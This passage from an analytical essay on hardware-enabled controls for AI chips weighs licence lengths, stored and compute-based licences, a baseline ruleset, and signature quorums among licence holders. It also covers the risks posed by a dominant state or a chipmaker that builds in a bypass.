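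Longer licences give the holders less control. If they stop licensing a project they find dangerous, its chips keep running for an average of 3.5 days with weekly licences, 45 days with 90-day licences and six months with one-year licences. A developer could start and finish a three-month training run on a single set of quarterly licences.

Storing licences in advance has a similar effect. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) suggests that a chip could keep several unused licences in permanent memory to avoid unnecessary interruptions. A chip storing four weekly licences could run for four weeks after the holders decided to stop it. The holders would have to account for stored licences when deciding how quickly they might need to act.

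As in Petrie's design, licences in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) would run out after a set amount of computing rather than a set time. An owner who expected a blockade could therefore make the allowance last longer by running only urgent work. A hospital might get through a long dispute this way, but so might a secret project that put its dangerous work first.

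Longer licences offer less protection in Petrie's design because a chip that restarts during a dispute loses whatever allowance it had left. A power cut, or an attack on a data centre's electricity supply, could turn a slow blockade into an immediate shutdown.

### A baseline ruleset

A baseline ruleset would limit the damage even if the dispute never ended. Petrie and colleagues describe two kinds of computing it could allow permanently. One is any work on a cluster that is too small to be very dangerous and whose outside connection is too slow for anyone to make it part of a larger one. The other is work that designated authorities have approved as safe, such as running a particular AI model with particular safeguards, or a common scientific simulation.

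Most chips that run finished AI models might then operate without a licence, and their owners would need one only to develop new models. This would strengthen the case for a larger quorum. If the baseline preserved 80% of the chips' value during a blockade, a wrongful block would do only a fifth as much harm as a full shutdown. In the example with three blocs, requiring seven signatures would then be better than requiring five once a wrongful signature was more than 1.8 times as harmful as a full shutdown, down from nine times without the baseline.

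A baseline would also discourage hostage-taking. Buchanan and Tullock argue that members bargain less hard when they have less to gain from it. A bloc that could stop only new training runs would have less leverage over the others than one that could stop all AI services, though the difference might be small for a state racing to build a better model.

The holders would permanently lose some control. Petrie and colleagues warn that an authority could not reliably force owners to update the baseline, so a bug or loophole might last as long as the chip. The holders might also lose the power to stop an approved model before researchers discovered that it was dangerous. And as algorithms improve, a cluster once too small to be dangerous may become dangerous.

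Adding work to the permanent list should need a very high quorum, unlike ordinary renewals. If a single state could approve its own work, it could use the list to escape the rules. Refusing to add work does relatively little harm, because the work can continue under an ordinary licence.

### What no quorum can repair

All these comparisons assume that some holders remain independent. If one state came to dominate all nine, it could sign or block under any quorum. Suppose there is a 2% chance of this during a chip's life, in addition to the risks from the three blocs. The chance of wrongful signing then rises from 2.8% to 4.7% with a quorum of five, and from 0.1% to 2.1% with a quorum of seven. It is at least 2% even if all nine holders must sign.

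Requiring more signatures doesn't help if the chipmaker has added its own key or a way to skip the check, so the holders would need to inspect designs and finished chips whichever quorum they chose. The maker could also design a chip that ignores valid licences, which would give it a veto that the holders could not remove, even if they all agreed.

If the chipmaker implemented it honestly, a baseline ruleset built into the chips could limit what a dominant state could achieve by refusing to sign. It couldn't stop that state from licensing its own dangerous projects.
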